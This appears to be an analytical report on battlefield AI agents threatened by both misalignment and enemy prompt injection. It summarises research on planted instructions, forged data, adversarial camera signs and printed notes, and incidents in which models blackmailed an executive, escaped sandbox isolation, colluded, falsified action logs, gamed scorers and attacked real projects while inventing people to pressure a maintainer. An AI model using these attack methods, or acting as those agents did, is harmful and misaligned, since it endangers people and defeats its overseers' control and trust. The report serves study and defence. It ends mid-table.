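# Battlefield AI agents that are both misaligned and fed hostile inputs by an enemy

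## What a battlefield AI agent is and the two ways it can be turned

A battlefield AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Gemini, that pursues a military task over several steps by using tools to search, send messages, run code or direct sensors. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent repeatedly looks things up and acts on what it finds, and a headquarters can leave it running for hours.

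Such an agent can turn against its operators in two ways. Its model may pursue goals that its developers and operators did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Or an enemy may plant text or images in the material the agent reads, and the model may treat them as instructions. This is called prompt injection. Engineers have built protections against each problem, but there is very little research on agents that have both at once.

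### How an agent works

The agent works in a loop that starts when an operator writes a task. Software around the model gathers everything the model will read into one long sequence, called the context. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, the operator's task, documents, and stored notes. The model reads the context and writes a short piece of text, which may be a tool call, such as a search with its search terms. The software runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again and writes its next call. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit that the software sets.

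The model produces only text, and the surrounding software turns some of that text into action. Each step depends on what the agent has collected so far, so a bad document from the third step can still affect the thirtieth.

A hypothetical agent at a brigade headquarters reads intercepted enemy messages and can retask surveillance drones. An officer orders it to find an artillery battery that moved overnight. The agent searches the intercepts, finds two messages that mention a quarry, checks which drone is nearest, sends that drone to the quarry, reads the image analysis and reports back. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a similar system whose agents combine intercepted communications between enemy commanders with satellite imagery and civilians' social media posts, then give analysts a ranked list of targets. That system only proposes targets for people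 to choose from, while the brigade's agent can redirect a drone itself.

The officer's order and the enemy's messages reach the model in the same stream. The software can mark where each passage came from, and developers train models to give an operator's words priority over words in a document. But the markers are also part of the model's input, and the priority is a learned tendency. Older software, such as databases, has also confused data with commands, but there programmers can pass data in a form that the machine will never execute. Language models have no equally firm separation between data and commands.

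Freestone raises a more general version of this worry in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre. Freestone argues that ordinary language is a poor medium for commanding machines because it is ambiguous and depends on context, whereas a programming language gives each symbol one meaning and spells everything out. Military communication falls between the two, because brevity codes, fixed formats for orders and reading orders back all reduce ambiguity without removing it. Freestone also treats informing someone as a kind of delayed command, since it changes what they will later do. That is a very broad definition of command, but it fits an agent rather well, because a report that "the bridge is down" may change where the drone goes even though it isn't an order.

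Freestone considers language models relatively safe for low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, but advises against using them for tasks that involve high trust or autonomous decisions. This distinction is hard to maintain for an agent, because summarising intercepts is no longer low-stakes once the same agent can act on the summary.

### Misalignment and prompt injection

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, define misalignment as a situation in which a model's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. Nothing in that definition requires malice, or even anything dramatic. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns in training to put easily confirmed, low-value targets ahead of high-value ones. Suppose that happened to the brigade's agent, because its developers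 rewarded it for confirmed sightings. It would keep sending drones to look at trucks on open roads, where cameras confirm a sighting within minutes, and the battery under the trees would go unobserved. No enemy has touched the system. (Whether deployed models show worse conduct than this, such as deliberate concealment, is a question of evidence; Pistillo and colleagues themselves caution that behaviour in adversarial tests need not carry over to deployment.)

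Now suppose that the model is sound, but the enemy guesses that a machine reads its radio traffic. It sends a message over a channel that it expects the brigade to intercept. One sentence tells whatever system is reading that the search of the quarry is complete and that all aircraft should go north. If the model treats this sentence as an instruction and calls the retasking tool, the enemy has moved the brigade's drone through prompt injection. The enemy could also send false data without an instruction, such as a report that the battery went north. This can work on an agent that follows only its operators' orders, because those orders include acting on what it learns.

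In both cases the brigade sees a drone in the wrong place, but the two causes need different remedies. Removing the hostile inputs from the intercepts fixes the injected failure, but it doesn't stop a misaligned agent from photographing trucks.

The two categories can overlap, because a fault inside the model can be triggered from outside. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list both spoofed sensor data and models with backdoors under "adversarial compromise". A model with a backdoor has been tampered with so that it behaves normally in testing but turns against its operators when a particular trigger appears.

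Two further terms help describe how much harm either threat could do. An affordance is something the agent is technically able to do through its tools, permissions and connections. Propensity is how likely the model is to take a harmful action when it is able to. The brigade's agent has the affordance of moving drones. Requiring an officer's approval before each move would weaken that affordance, whatever the agent's propensities. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) relays a case from outside the military in which a company's agent wiped a live production database. The model's reasons are open to debate, but it had the affordance because somebody had given it the means.

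Engineers can in principle list an agent's affordances by inspecting its configuration, but they have to estimate its propensities by testing it in situations that resemble real ones. Affordances also matter equally for both threats, because a misaligned model and an enemy who has successfully injected a command can both act only through the tools the agent already has, unless one of those tools can be used to gain others.

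### What armed forces had fielded by late 2026

Most of the public record concerns the United States, but a little covers other countries. Freestone, for example, describes Ukrainian soldiers typing questions into a mobile app from the software company Palantir, on a platform that also lets users build agents.

The largest American system is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the tier for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, until the company insisted on contract terms against its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons.

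The most plausible figure for regular users of the portal is about half a million, though this is one official's rough estimate. It comes from James Mazol, a senior research official quoted in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, who was describing near-daily users. He also said that the number of people who had used the portal at least once had reached 1.7 million in September. That cumulative count was 1.3 million at the start of May, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements* from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), and 1.6 million in late June, according to CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI office. Other claims don't fit these figures. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, saying that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", which was probably the cumulative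 count. In the same week as Mazol's remarks, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's cumulative count.

Staff have also built agents on the portal. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports an official's claim that they built 100,000 in about two weeks, and by May the department put the total at "hundreds of thousands". Neither figure shows how many agents are still running or what tools they can use. Some may be little more than saved instructions for a routine chore, such as filling in travel forms, which Vincent mentions as one use. Still, a defence intelligence security official told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

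Accounts of AI on classified networks tend to go beyond the evidence. In May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers information up to secret, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools. Pistillo and colleagues cite the announcement as evidence that models "are now deployed" there, but it shows only agreements to deploy them, and in September Mazol still wrote of the spread to secret and top-secret networks in the future tense. At least one model was available on classified networks earlier, however. In February, The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, drawing on Reuters, described Claude as already available there through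 third-party providers.

How far agents have spread depends on the kind of work.

**Office work** has the best documentation, and most of what people do on GenAI.mil appears to belong here.

The next use is **intelligence analysis** and the planning that depends on it. During the 2026 war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 applications in two weeks inside Maven, the military's data and targeting platform, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). The team used a Palantir product that coordinates AI agents. One tool collected incoming State Department cables and summarised those that might affect basing or overflight. It is the closest documented example to the brigade's agent because it takes in messages written by outsiders, although these outsiders were friendly diplomats. The account rests on a single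 interview and leaves unclear whether the cable tool was an agent. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with higher command, according to *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a summary of findings by Congress's auditors from the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

Among agents that act, the military has been most open about those used for **cyber work**. Army Cyber Command began building them in April, and in October its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, listed their missions as operating, defending and attacking networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying that a human is still in the loop for all of this work. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes him as saying that no agent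 had "strayed to this point". He credited tight limits on what the agents may do. The clean record is therefore much weaker evidence of what the agents tend to do than of what they are able to do, and the command intends to loosen the limits step by step.

**Targeting support** is the purpose of Agent Network, a programme the Pentagon unveiled on 25 June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The announcement does not show that the agents have been used. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe AI decision-support systems as operational, most recently in Iran, but such systems do not necessarily contain agents in the sense used here.

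None of these accounts describes a language-model agent **controlling weapons**. The auditors' examples closest to weapons are target-recognising sensors on a planned infantry fighting vehicle and on uncrewed vessels, and software that lets air and sea drones from different makers operate together. Much of this field is secret, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

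The brigade's agent therefore goes a little beyond what has been publicly documented. Agents that work on intelligence and operational data exist or are on the way. An agent that reads the enemy's own words and can move aircraft in response is a short step from them, and with that step both threats start to have physical consequences.

### Two sets of protections

Input-side defences, such as filters on what the agent reads, are meant to stop hostile content from steering it. Model-side checks, such as testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, are meant to detect or stop harmful conduct that originates in the model. Either kind of protection can rest on an unstated assumption about the other threat. For example, a filter may protect the mission only if the model would follow its orders once the hostile text was removed, and monitoring based on the agent's records may work only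 if the enemy has not influenced those records.

Suppose the brigade's drone flies north, and investigators find the injected message in the log. They will reasonably blame the enemy and improve the filter. But if the northern road was also full of trucks, and the model had learned to prefer trucks, the drone might have gone there even without the message, in which case a better filter would not send it to the quarry instead. The joint threat is a misaligned model and enemy-controlled inputs in the same agent. The question is whether protections built for one threat still work when the other is present.

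## How enemy content reaches an agent

An enemy who wants the brigade's drone to fly north can plant an order telling it to, or can lie about where an artillery battery is. Both put hostile content into the agent's context, but most existing defences check only for planted orders.

### Planted instructions and false data

Suppose the brigade intercepts one message with two sentences in it. The first addresses whatever software is reading and tells it to send every aircraft north. The second looks like routine artillery traffic and reports that the battery has reached a wood twelve kilometres north of the quarry. The first sentence is a prompt injection, and the second is false data. (False data need not be text. A spoofed sensor track can do the same job.)

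Even if the brigade had a perfect filter that deleted every instruction not written by its own officers, the filter would delete only the first sentence. The second would remain because it contains no instruction. The agent would then follow its orders correctly and send the drone to an empty wood. A filter strict enough to remove the second sentence would also remove the true position reports that the agent exists to find, because they look exactly the same. Only evidence from outside the message, such as a radio bearing that points back to the quarry, could expose the lie.

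Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, put a related distinction into notation. They write the model's decision as LLM(I, D), where I stands for the instructions and D for the data. The data has two parts. Trusted data, D_T, comes from the tools themselves, like the sender's address that a mail service attaches to an email. Untrusted data, D_U, is whatever outsiders can write, like the body of that email. The attacker adds some content, D_A, to the untrusted part. When an instruction injection succeeds, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's content belonged to the instructions:

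LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I + D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In what Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, the model behaves almost as if that content belonged to the trusted data:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + D_A, D_U))

In the second case, the agent still pursues its user's task but relies on information the attacker supplied. For example, the body of one email can imitate the layout that separates emails, so that the model reads it as two emails, the second from a colleague who never wrote one. An imperfect imitation may be enough, because a language model interprets layout more loosely than ordinary software, which recognises only exact separators.

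At the brigade, a forgery like this could make an enemy transmission look like a report from a friendly patrol. That is worse than the lie about the wood, which the agent can discount because it at least has the right information about who was speaking. The plain lie needs no forgery, however. It stays in the untrusted data, and it works because that data is the intelligence the agent has to use. Choi and colleagues write that a model must not rely on untrusted data for sensitive decisions without proper validation, which is sound advice for a shopping assistant but much harder for an intelligence agent to follow.

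Their measurements support the worry about filters. Across six models without special protection, forged records succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of attempts in a common data format and in 33.3 to 100 per cent on web-page data. Against agents with state-of-the-art defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7 per cent of the time, but data injection succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time. Choi and colleagues also built working attacks on commercial products. Some coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, ran an outsider's commands because they mistook the outsider for the project's maintainer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports. All of these attacks were on civilian software, and nobody has published the equivalent rates for a military agent's intercept feed.

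### Misuse by the agent's own user

An officer, or somebody with a stolen login, may also make a harmful request that the agent should refuse. Unlike an enemy's planted instructions or false data, this request arrives through the channel that developers train models to obey.

The evaluation company Vals AI tested this situation in a study published on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* describes how the researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, generated nearly 200 drone-camera views of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, showing soldiers, civilians and ambulances, and asked commercial models to mark the military targets. About half of the models did so at once, according to Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*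 reports that, when given plain requests, Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 per cent of its responses and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did so in only 6 per cent, but its rate rose to 92 per cent when the researchers presented the scene as fiction. These figures include responses with incorrect marks.

A separate test used real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. A strike on the school in February had killed more than 100 children. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, says Opus 5.5 picked the school as a military objective in 22 of 32 runs. OpenAI's models never picked it on a plain request, but three of them picked it in 9, 11 and 13 runs under the fictional framing. The test does not connect any model to the actual strike.

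The researchers, acting as the user, supplied everything in these tests, so a filter on incoming intelligence would have had nothing to remove. Anthropic responded that it bans users who behave this way. That is reasonable for a public product but would work poorly in an army, where asking for targets may be someone's job, though marking a school as a target is an error whoever asks. Jaff and Ozerov left out military doctrine, legal checks and human review, and they had no access to the models that companies tailor for government, so their rates are weak evidence of how a real targeting cell would perform.

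In one test sequence, changing only the images cut Opus 5.5's refusals from roughly 90 per cent to 20 per cent, so the model's willingness to help depended on the data as well as the request. This result is relevant to hostile inputs, but the researchers had complete control of the images, which an enemy normally would not.

Anthropic reports that its threat-intelligence team has found people misusing its models outside tests, for surveillance and in connection with conventional weapons.

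### Five channels

Intercepted and captured documents require the least effort from the enemy, which only has to send a message or leave papers behind for the brigade to collect and pass to its agent. Armies planted false papers on each other long before computers, and the only difference here is that an AI agent reads them. The enemy learns little about the result, because it gets no reply and may never know whether the brigade collected the message. If a drone turns north twenty minutes later, the enemy can guess that the message worked, but the drone may have turned for another reason.

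An enemy needs an account or a website to put content into open-source feeds, such as social media, news sites and public photographs. The decision-support system that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe reads civilians' posts, and an enemy can pose as a civilian. The enemy can also post a hundred versions of the same claim at almost no cost. A website's owner can see that something fetched a page, but not how a model interpreted it.

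A third channel is another agent. In a network of agents like the one the Marine Corps is testing, the enemy needs to reach only one agent that reads outside material. If that agent summarises the false position report and passes the summary on, the next agent receives it from a friendly source. Nothing marks it as an enemy claim unless it carries its provenance, a record of where the information came from and who could have altered it. The enemy can observe even less through this channel, because it has to infer the behaviour of two systems from one drone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on injected text that copies itself from agent to agent.

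Stored memory can similarly carry enemy content forward in time. An agent that runs for hours saves notes and rereads them later. The enemy only has to get its text into the context once, provided the agent copies the substance into its notes. After that, deleting the original message doesn't help, because the agent has recorded the false position in its own words. Any visible result may come days later, if at all. This follows from how agents work, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the other channels. Dziemian and colleagues gave the attacker and the agent a single turn each, so they could not observe what an agent would save and reuse.

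To put text where a drone's camera can see it, the enemy needs physical access to something in view, such as a roof or the side of a vehicle, and doesn't need a network connection. This route gives the enemy the best feedback of the five, since anyone standing nearby can watch what the drone does next. But the enemy's own people may have to stand there, and a human looking at the video may notice the text.

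### Signs and printed notes

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), partly funded by the US Air Force's research office, reports the most detailed experiments on text that a camera can read. It assumes an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle or hack its camera but can place a sign where the camera will see it. The attacker also knows the vehicle's general task and its model's standing instructions, and can test signs on the same model beforehand.

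Their method first uses a second language model to propose short texts, and the target model's answers to identify which ones work. An optimiser then searches for the best combination of text and colours, scoring each candidate sign on a set of images because a real attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will capture. Signs fitted to a single view of a rooftop succeeded 84 per cent of the time on that view but only 48 per cent on new ones, whereas signs fitted to many views did about as well on new views as on the ones they were fitted to.

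The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL on three simulated or photographic tasks. In the landing task, a drone had to choose an empty roof over a crowded one. In the tracking task, it had to find a particular police car. In the driving task, a car had to respond correctly to traffic and pedestrians. The researchers then printed signs and placed them in front of a small robotic vehicle whose correct command was to stop. The figures below are percentages of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. Those for the first three tasks come from images the optimiser had not seen.

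| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing (simulated images) | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Tracking (simulated images) | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving (street photographs, sign added digitally) | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robotic vehicle, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robotic vehicle, printed sign to one side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

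In another simulation, which ran the whole flight, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the unsafe one in 92 per cent of runs when there was a sign.

In the columns without a sign, where nobody had attacked it, InternVL still chose the crowded roof in about a fifth of cases, so the sign added roughly 30 percentage points rather than 52. An investigator therefore could not tell from one bad landing alone whether the sign had caused it.

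Burbano and colleagues describe all of these attacks as command hijacking, but some of the signs contained no instructions. In the tracking task, the planted text was a false label on the wrong car. This report classes that as false data, and a filter that removed only instructions would have let it through. For both models, the attack had a higher success rate in this task than in the other two.

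*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) studied a simpler attack that used no optimisation. The researchers photographed a real table holding fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. A model had to say what a robot arm should pick up and where to put it. The team combined 20 hostile notes and one harmless note with three table layouts and three wordings of the operator's command, and ran every combination ten times on each of three models, for a total of 5,670 trials. The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never produced an outcome that an attacker wanted.

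Success rates varied widely between notes. Those that looked like ordinary workplace labels never worked, while those that claimed some official authority succeeded in 57 to 80 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command. The most explicit command, which spelled out the full sorting rule, raised Gemini's overall success rate to 41.2 per cent, apparently because notes could then offer a replacement for the rule. This might trouble a military reader, since the usual remedy for a misunderstood order is to make it more explicit.

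Both studies suggest that the models read the situation correctly but gave the planted text too much weight. In the vehicle trial, GPT-4o recognised that moving forward could cause a collision and issued the command anyway. Samarakoon and colleagues found that the model's stated reasoning referred to the note in 99.9 per cent of successful attacks, although they identified these references by keyword, a crude method. They attribute Qwen's low rate mainly to the model paying less attention to text in the scene. If that is right, a model that reads better may be easier to attack, which is also how Burbano and colleagues explain GPT-4o's higher rates on new images. Covering all text in the images stopped every attack on the sorting task, but a reconnaissance drone often needs to read vehicle markings.

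### A public competition

The largest body of evidence on instructions planted in documents, web pages and tool results comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one, participants had to get an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

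Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5 per cent of attempts, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, in 8.5 per cent. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and saw the agent's response immediately. These are good reasons to expect lower success rates in the field. But the published rate divides successes by all attempts, including practice runs that participants never submitted for judging. About 13 per cent of the roughly 67,600 submitted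 attacks succeeded.

Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 tries. At 8.5 per cent, it would take eight. Real attempts are not independent, and an enemy that filled its own radio net with strange messages would attract attention, though similar messages on social media might not. The models in the competition, like those in the two camera studies, have since been superseded, so these rates should not be read as current figures for any fielded system.

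### The closed-network objection

Enemy content can reach an intelligence agent on a classified military network even though the network has no open connection to the internet. The agent's purpose is to read what the enemy produces, so the brigade itself brings in intercepts, captured files and drone video, and the enemy never needs to connect. Because isolation controls who can connect to the network, it is a strong reason to think enemy text won't reach an agent that fills in travel forms.

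Language models have probably already done this kind of work. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, drawing on press reports, says American forces in Iran relied on Claude within Maven for tasks including intelligence assessments, but it doesn't say what material Claude read. The Pentagon has since removed Anthropic's models from defence platforms, except for some intelligence uses, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

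Isolation does deprive the enemy of knowledge about the agent. Burbano and colleagues' attacker knew the model's standing instructions, Choi and colleagues' attacker knew the format of the data, and the competitors saw everything the agent had read. An enemy outside a classified network may have none of this. It can rehearse on a commercial version of the model, but the results can mislead if the agent runs on a different one. One of Samarakoon and colleagues' notes worked every time on Gemini under two of the three commands and never on GPT-4o or Qwen. So a closed network probably lowers the success rate of planted instructions and forged records, though none of these teams measured by how much. It helps far less against the plain lie about the wood, because the enemy needs to know only what the brigade is looking for.

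Physical evidence is still limited. Only Burbano and colleagues tested their printed signs with a real vehicle, and they scored the commands the model gave for images from the vehicle's camera. Samarakoon and colleagues photographed real notes but never moved the arm, and the competition and the data-injection work were done entirely in software. None of the four teams reports an enemy using these methods against a military agent, but they were not looking for such cases, and an army deceived in this way would have good reason to keep it secret.

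## What misalignment means in a deployed agent and how strong the evidence is

Even if the enemy has not tampered with anything the brigade's agent reads, the agent could report that there is no artillery at the quarry while the battery is there under camouflage nets. At least four different faults could produce that report, and the officer who reads it cannot tell which one did.

### Four faults behind one wrong report

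The agent may be unable to do the job. If its image analysis can't distinguish a gun under netting from a heap of rock, it will miss the battery even though it is pursuing what the officer wants. This incapacity can get people killed, but it isn't misalignment, because nothing is wrong with the agent's goal.

Training may instead have taught the agent the wrong goal, such as the preference for easily confirmed trucks. That agent would make one quick pass over the quarry, return to the road, and truthfully report that it found nothing on that pass.

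Or the task may contain a loophole. Suppose the standing instructions count an area as searched once a drone has crossed it and stored images. The agent can satisfy that rule fastest by sending the drone over the quarry too high for its camera to pick out a gun. Researchers call exploiting a loophole like this reward hacking.

In the case of knowing deception, the images show gun barrels and the agent records them in its working notes, but it reports an empty quarry because confirming a battery would take the drone away from the trucks. The agent deceives to pursue its wrongly learned goal, so it has both faults.

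A workable standard for saying that a model "knew" its report was false is that it had the correct information, the report contradicted that information, and the contradiction helped the model achieve something. This standard doesn't require the model to have beliefs in the way a person does. The model's written reasoning is useful evidence but not proof, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced its answer.

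Engineers can distinguish the four by changing one condition at a time. If the agent couldn't do the task, sharper images should fix the problem. A stricter definition of "searched" closes the loophole, though the agent may find another. If the agent learned the wrong goal, it will keep favouring whatever is easy to confirm after both changes and in new tasks. To find deception, engineers would compare the agent's reports with its notes and check whether the two agree more often when an officer is going to look at the images. These tests take many runs, so a headquarters with a single report in the middle of a battle can't use them.

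### The model as an insider

American insider-threat rules cover anyone who uses authorised access to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly", whatever their motive. In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, published the memorandum in which Pistillo and colleagues apply these rules to AI. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) had already compared AI insiders to HAL, the shipboard computer in the film *2001*, and argued that a trusted AI insider that causes harm in pursuit of its goals had become a credible prospect.

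Pistillo and colleagues reduce the official definition to authorised access and an action that can damage national security, and argue that AI models now meet both conditions. For access, they point to the agents that staff have built on GenAI.mil, which may work with sensitive unclassified data. For harmful action, they sort behaviour that researchers have seen in experiments into categories that security officers already use. If a model secretly reports its employer to outsiders, that could be a leak, and if it copies itself to an outside server, that could be theft. If it exposes classified files by mistake, that is a spill. Most existing rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover a model's actions. The memorandum recommends adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, and control measures for behaviour that the testing and monitoring miss.

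The memorandum's boldest claim is that the risk from AI insiders is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human ones. That is reasonable as a statement about damage, because a leaked list of informants does the same harm whoever leaked it. But a definition that requires only access and harm also fits a faulty backup script that has authorised access and deletes a targeting database without intent. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show that a model resembles Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who spied for Moscow, whom the memorandum cites as a human precedent.

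The claim is an even weaker guide to catching insiders. Vetting officers look for debts, grievances and foreign contacts, but a model has none of these and can't be deterred by prison. Investigators can, however, return a model to the moment before its offence and run it again a hundred times, which was impossible with Hanssen. Unlike Hanssen, a model can also run as many copies, all with the same internal settings and so probably the same weaknesses. If the brigade's agent conceals gun barrels, the agents at the neighbouring brigades may well do the same on the same day.

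So governments could include models in their insider-risk programmes, as the memorandum recommends, without accepting that models and human insiders are alike. But they would have to design much of the programme from scratch. The memorandum first recommends testing each model adversarially in the circumstances of its intended use, which already goes well beyond what an army does to a human analyst.

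### What models have done

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) made AI insiders a familiar idea. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive who was about to shut the model down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Nobody had told the models to do harm, and they plainly understood the emails, so incapacity can't explain the result. But the researchers had designed the situation to produce a conflict, placing the compromising facts close together and leaving the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. They said they had seen no such conduct in real use. These models are also several generations old.

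The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, involved real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests of how well several models could exploit known software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

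OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

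It usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because the flaw they had to exploit did not allow a break-in. These agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating. But after reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to want information about how the scorer worked more than the answers, and that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

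The agents began by looking for a loophole and went on to attempt deception. At least a fifth of those in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in falsifying some of it, in what appeared to be small trials. They believed that the scorer would read this record to check how they had obtained their results, but OpenAI had never set up that check. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scoring software, not a person. Even so, such tampering could mislead an officer who relied on the same record to find out where a drone had been.

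The incident can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never appeared on the board. Those that did had often received an impossible task and could see hundreds of others already cheating. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they could not run new tests on the main model. Their remit did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

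Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, which had access to the real internet. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, which Kumari describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into approving it, but the attempt failed.

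Anthropic then replayed that run from a point where it had already gone wrong. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Because of that starting point, these rates don't measure how often an operator should expect such an attack in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative, because all four faced much the same situation and the other three usually did not attack.

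AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), tried to establish why the model had done it. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI tested whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Such a mistake would be closer to incapacity than to deception. AISI edited the model's summary of events to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When the researchers asked, the model agreed that going ahead would be harmful, and then went ahead. In other runs it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

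AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The one-sided errors suggest it, but a model that had met thousands of simulated targets in training might err in the same direction without motivated reasoning. The failure to respond to correction is harder to explain that way. Motivated reasoning falls somewhere between a mistake and a lie, and it would be dangerous in a targeting cell because an agent that has settled on a conclusion may read a warning that there are civilians in a building and find a reason why the warning doesn't apply.

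### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

In September AISI published a test designed around these incidents. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) measured how often models that were working on difficult cybersecurity challenges went on to attack software that had nothing to do with the challenge. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips harmful code into software on which other people rely.) Everything took place in simulation, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack:

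| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
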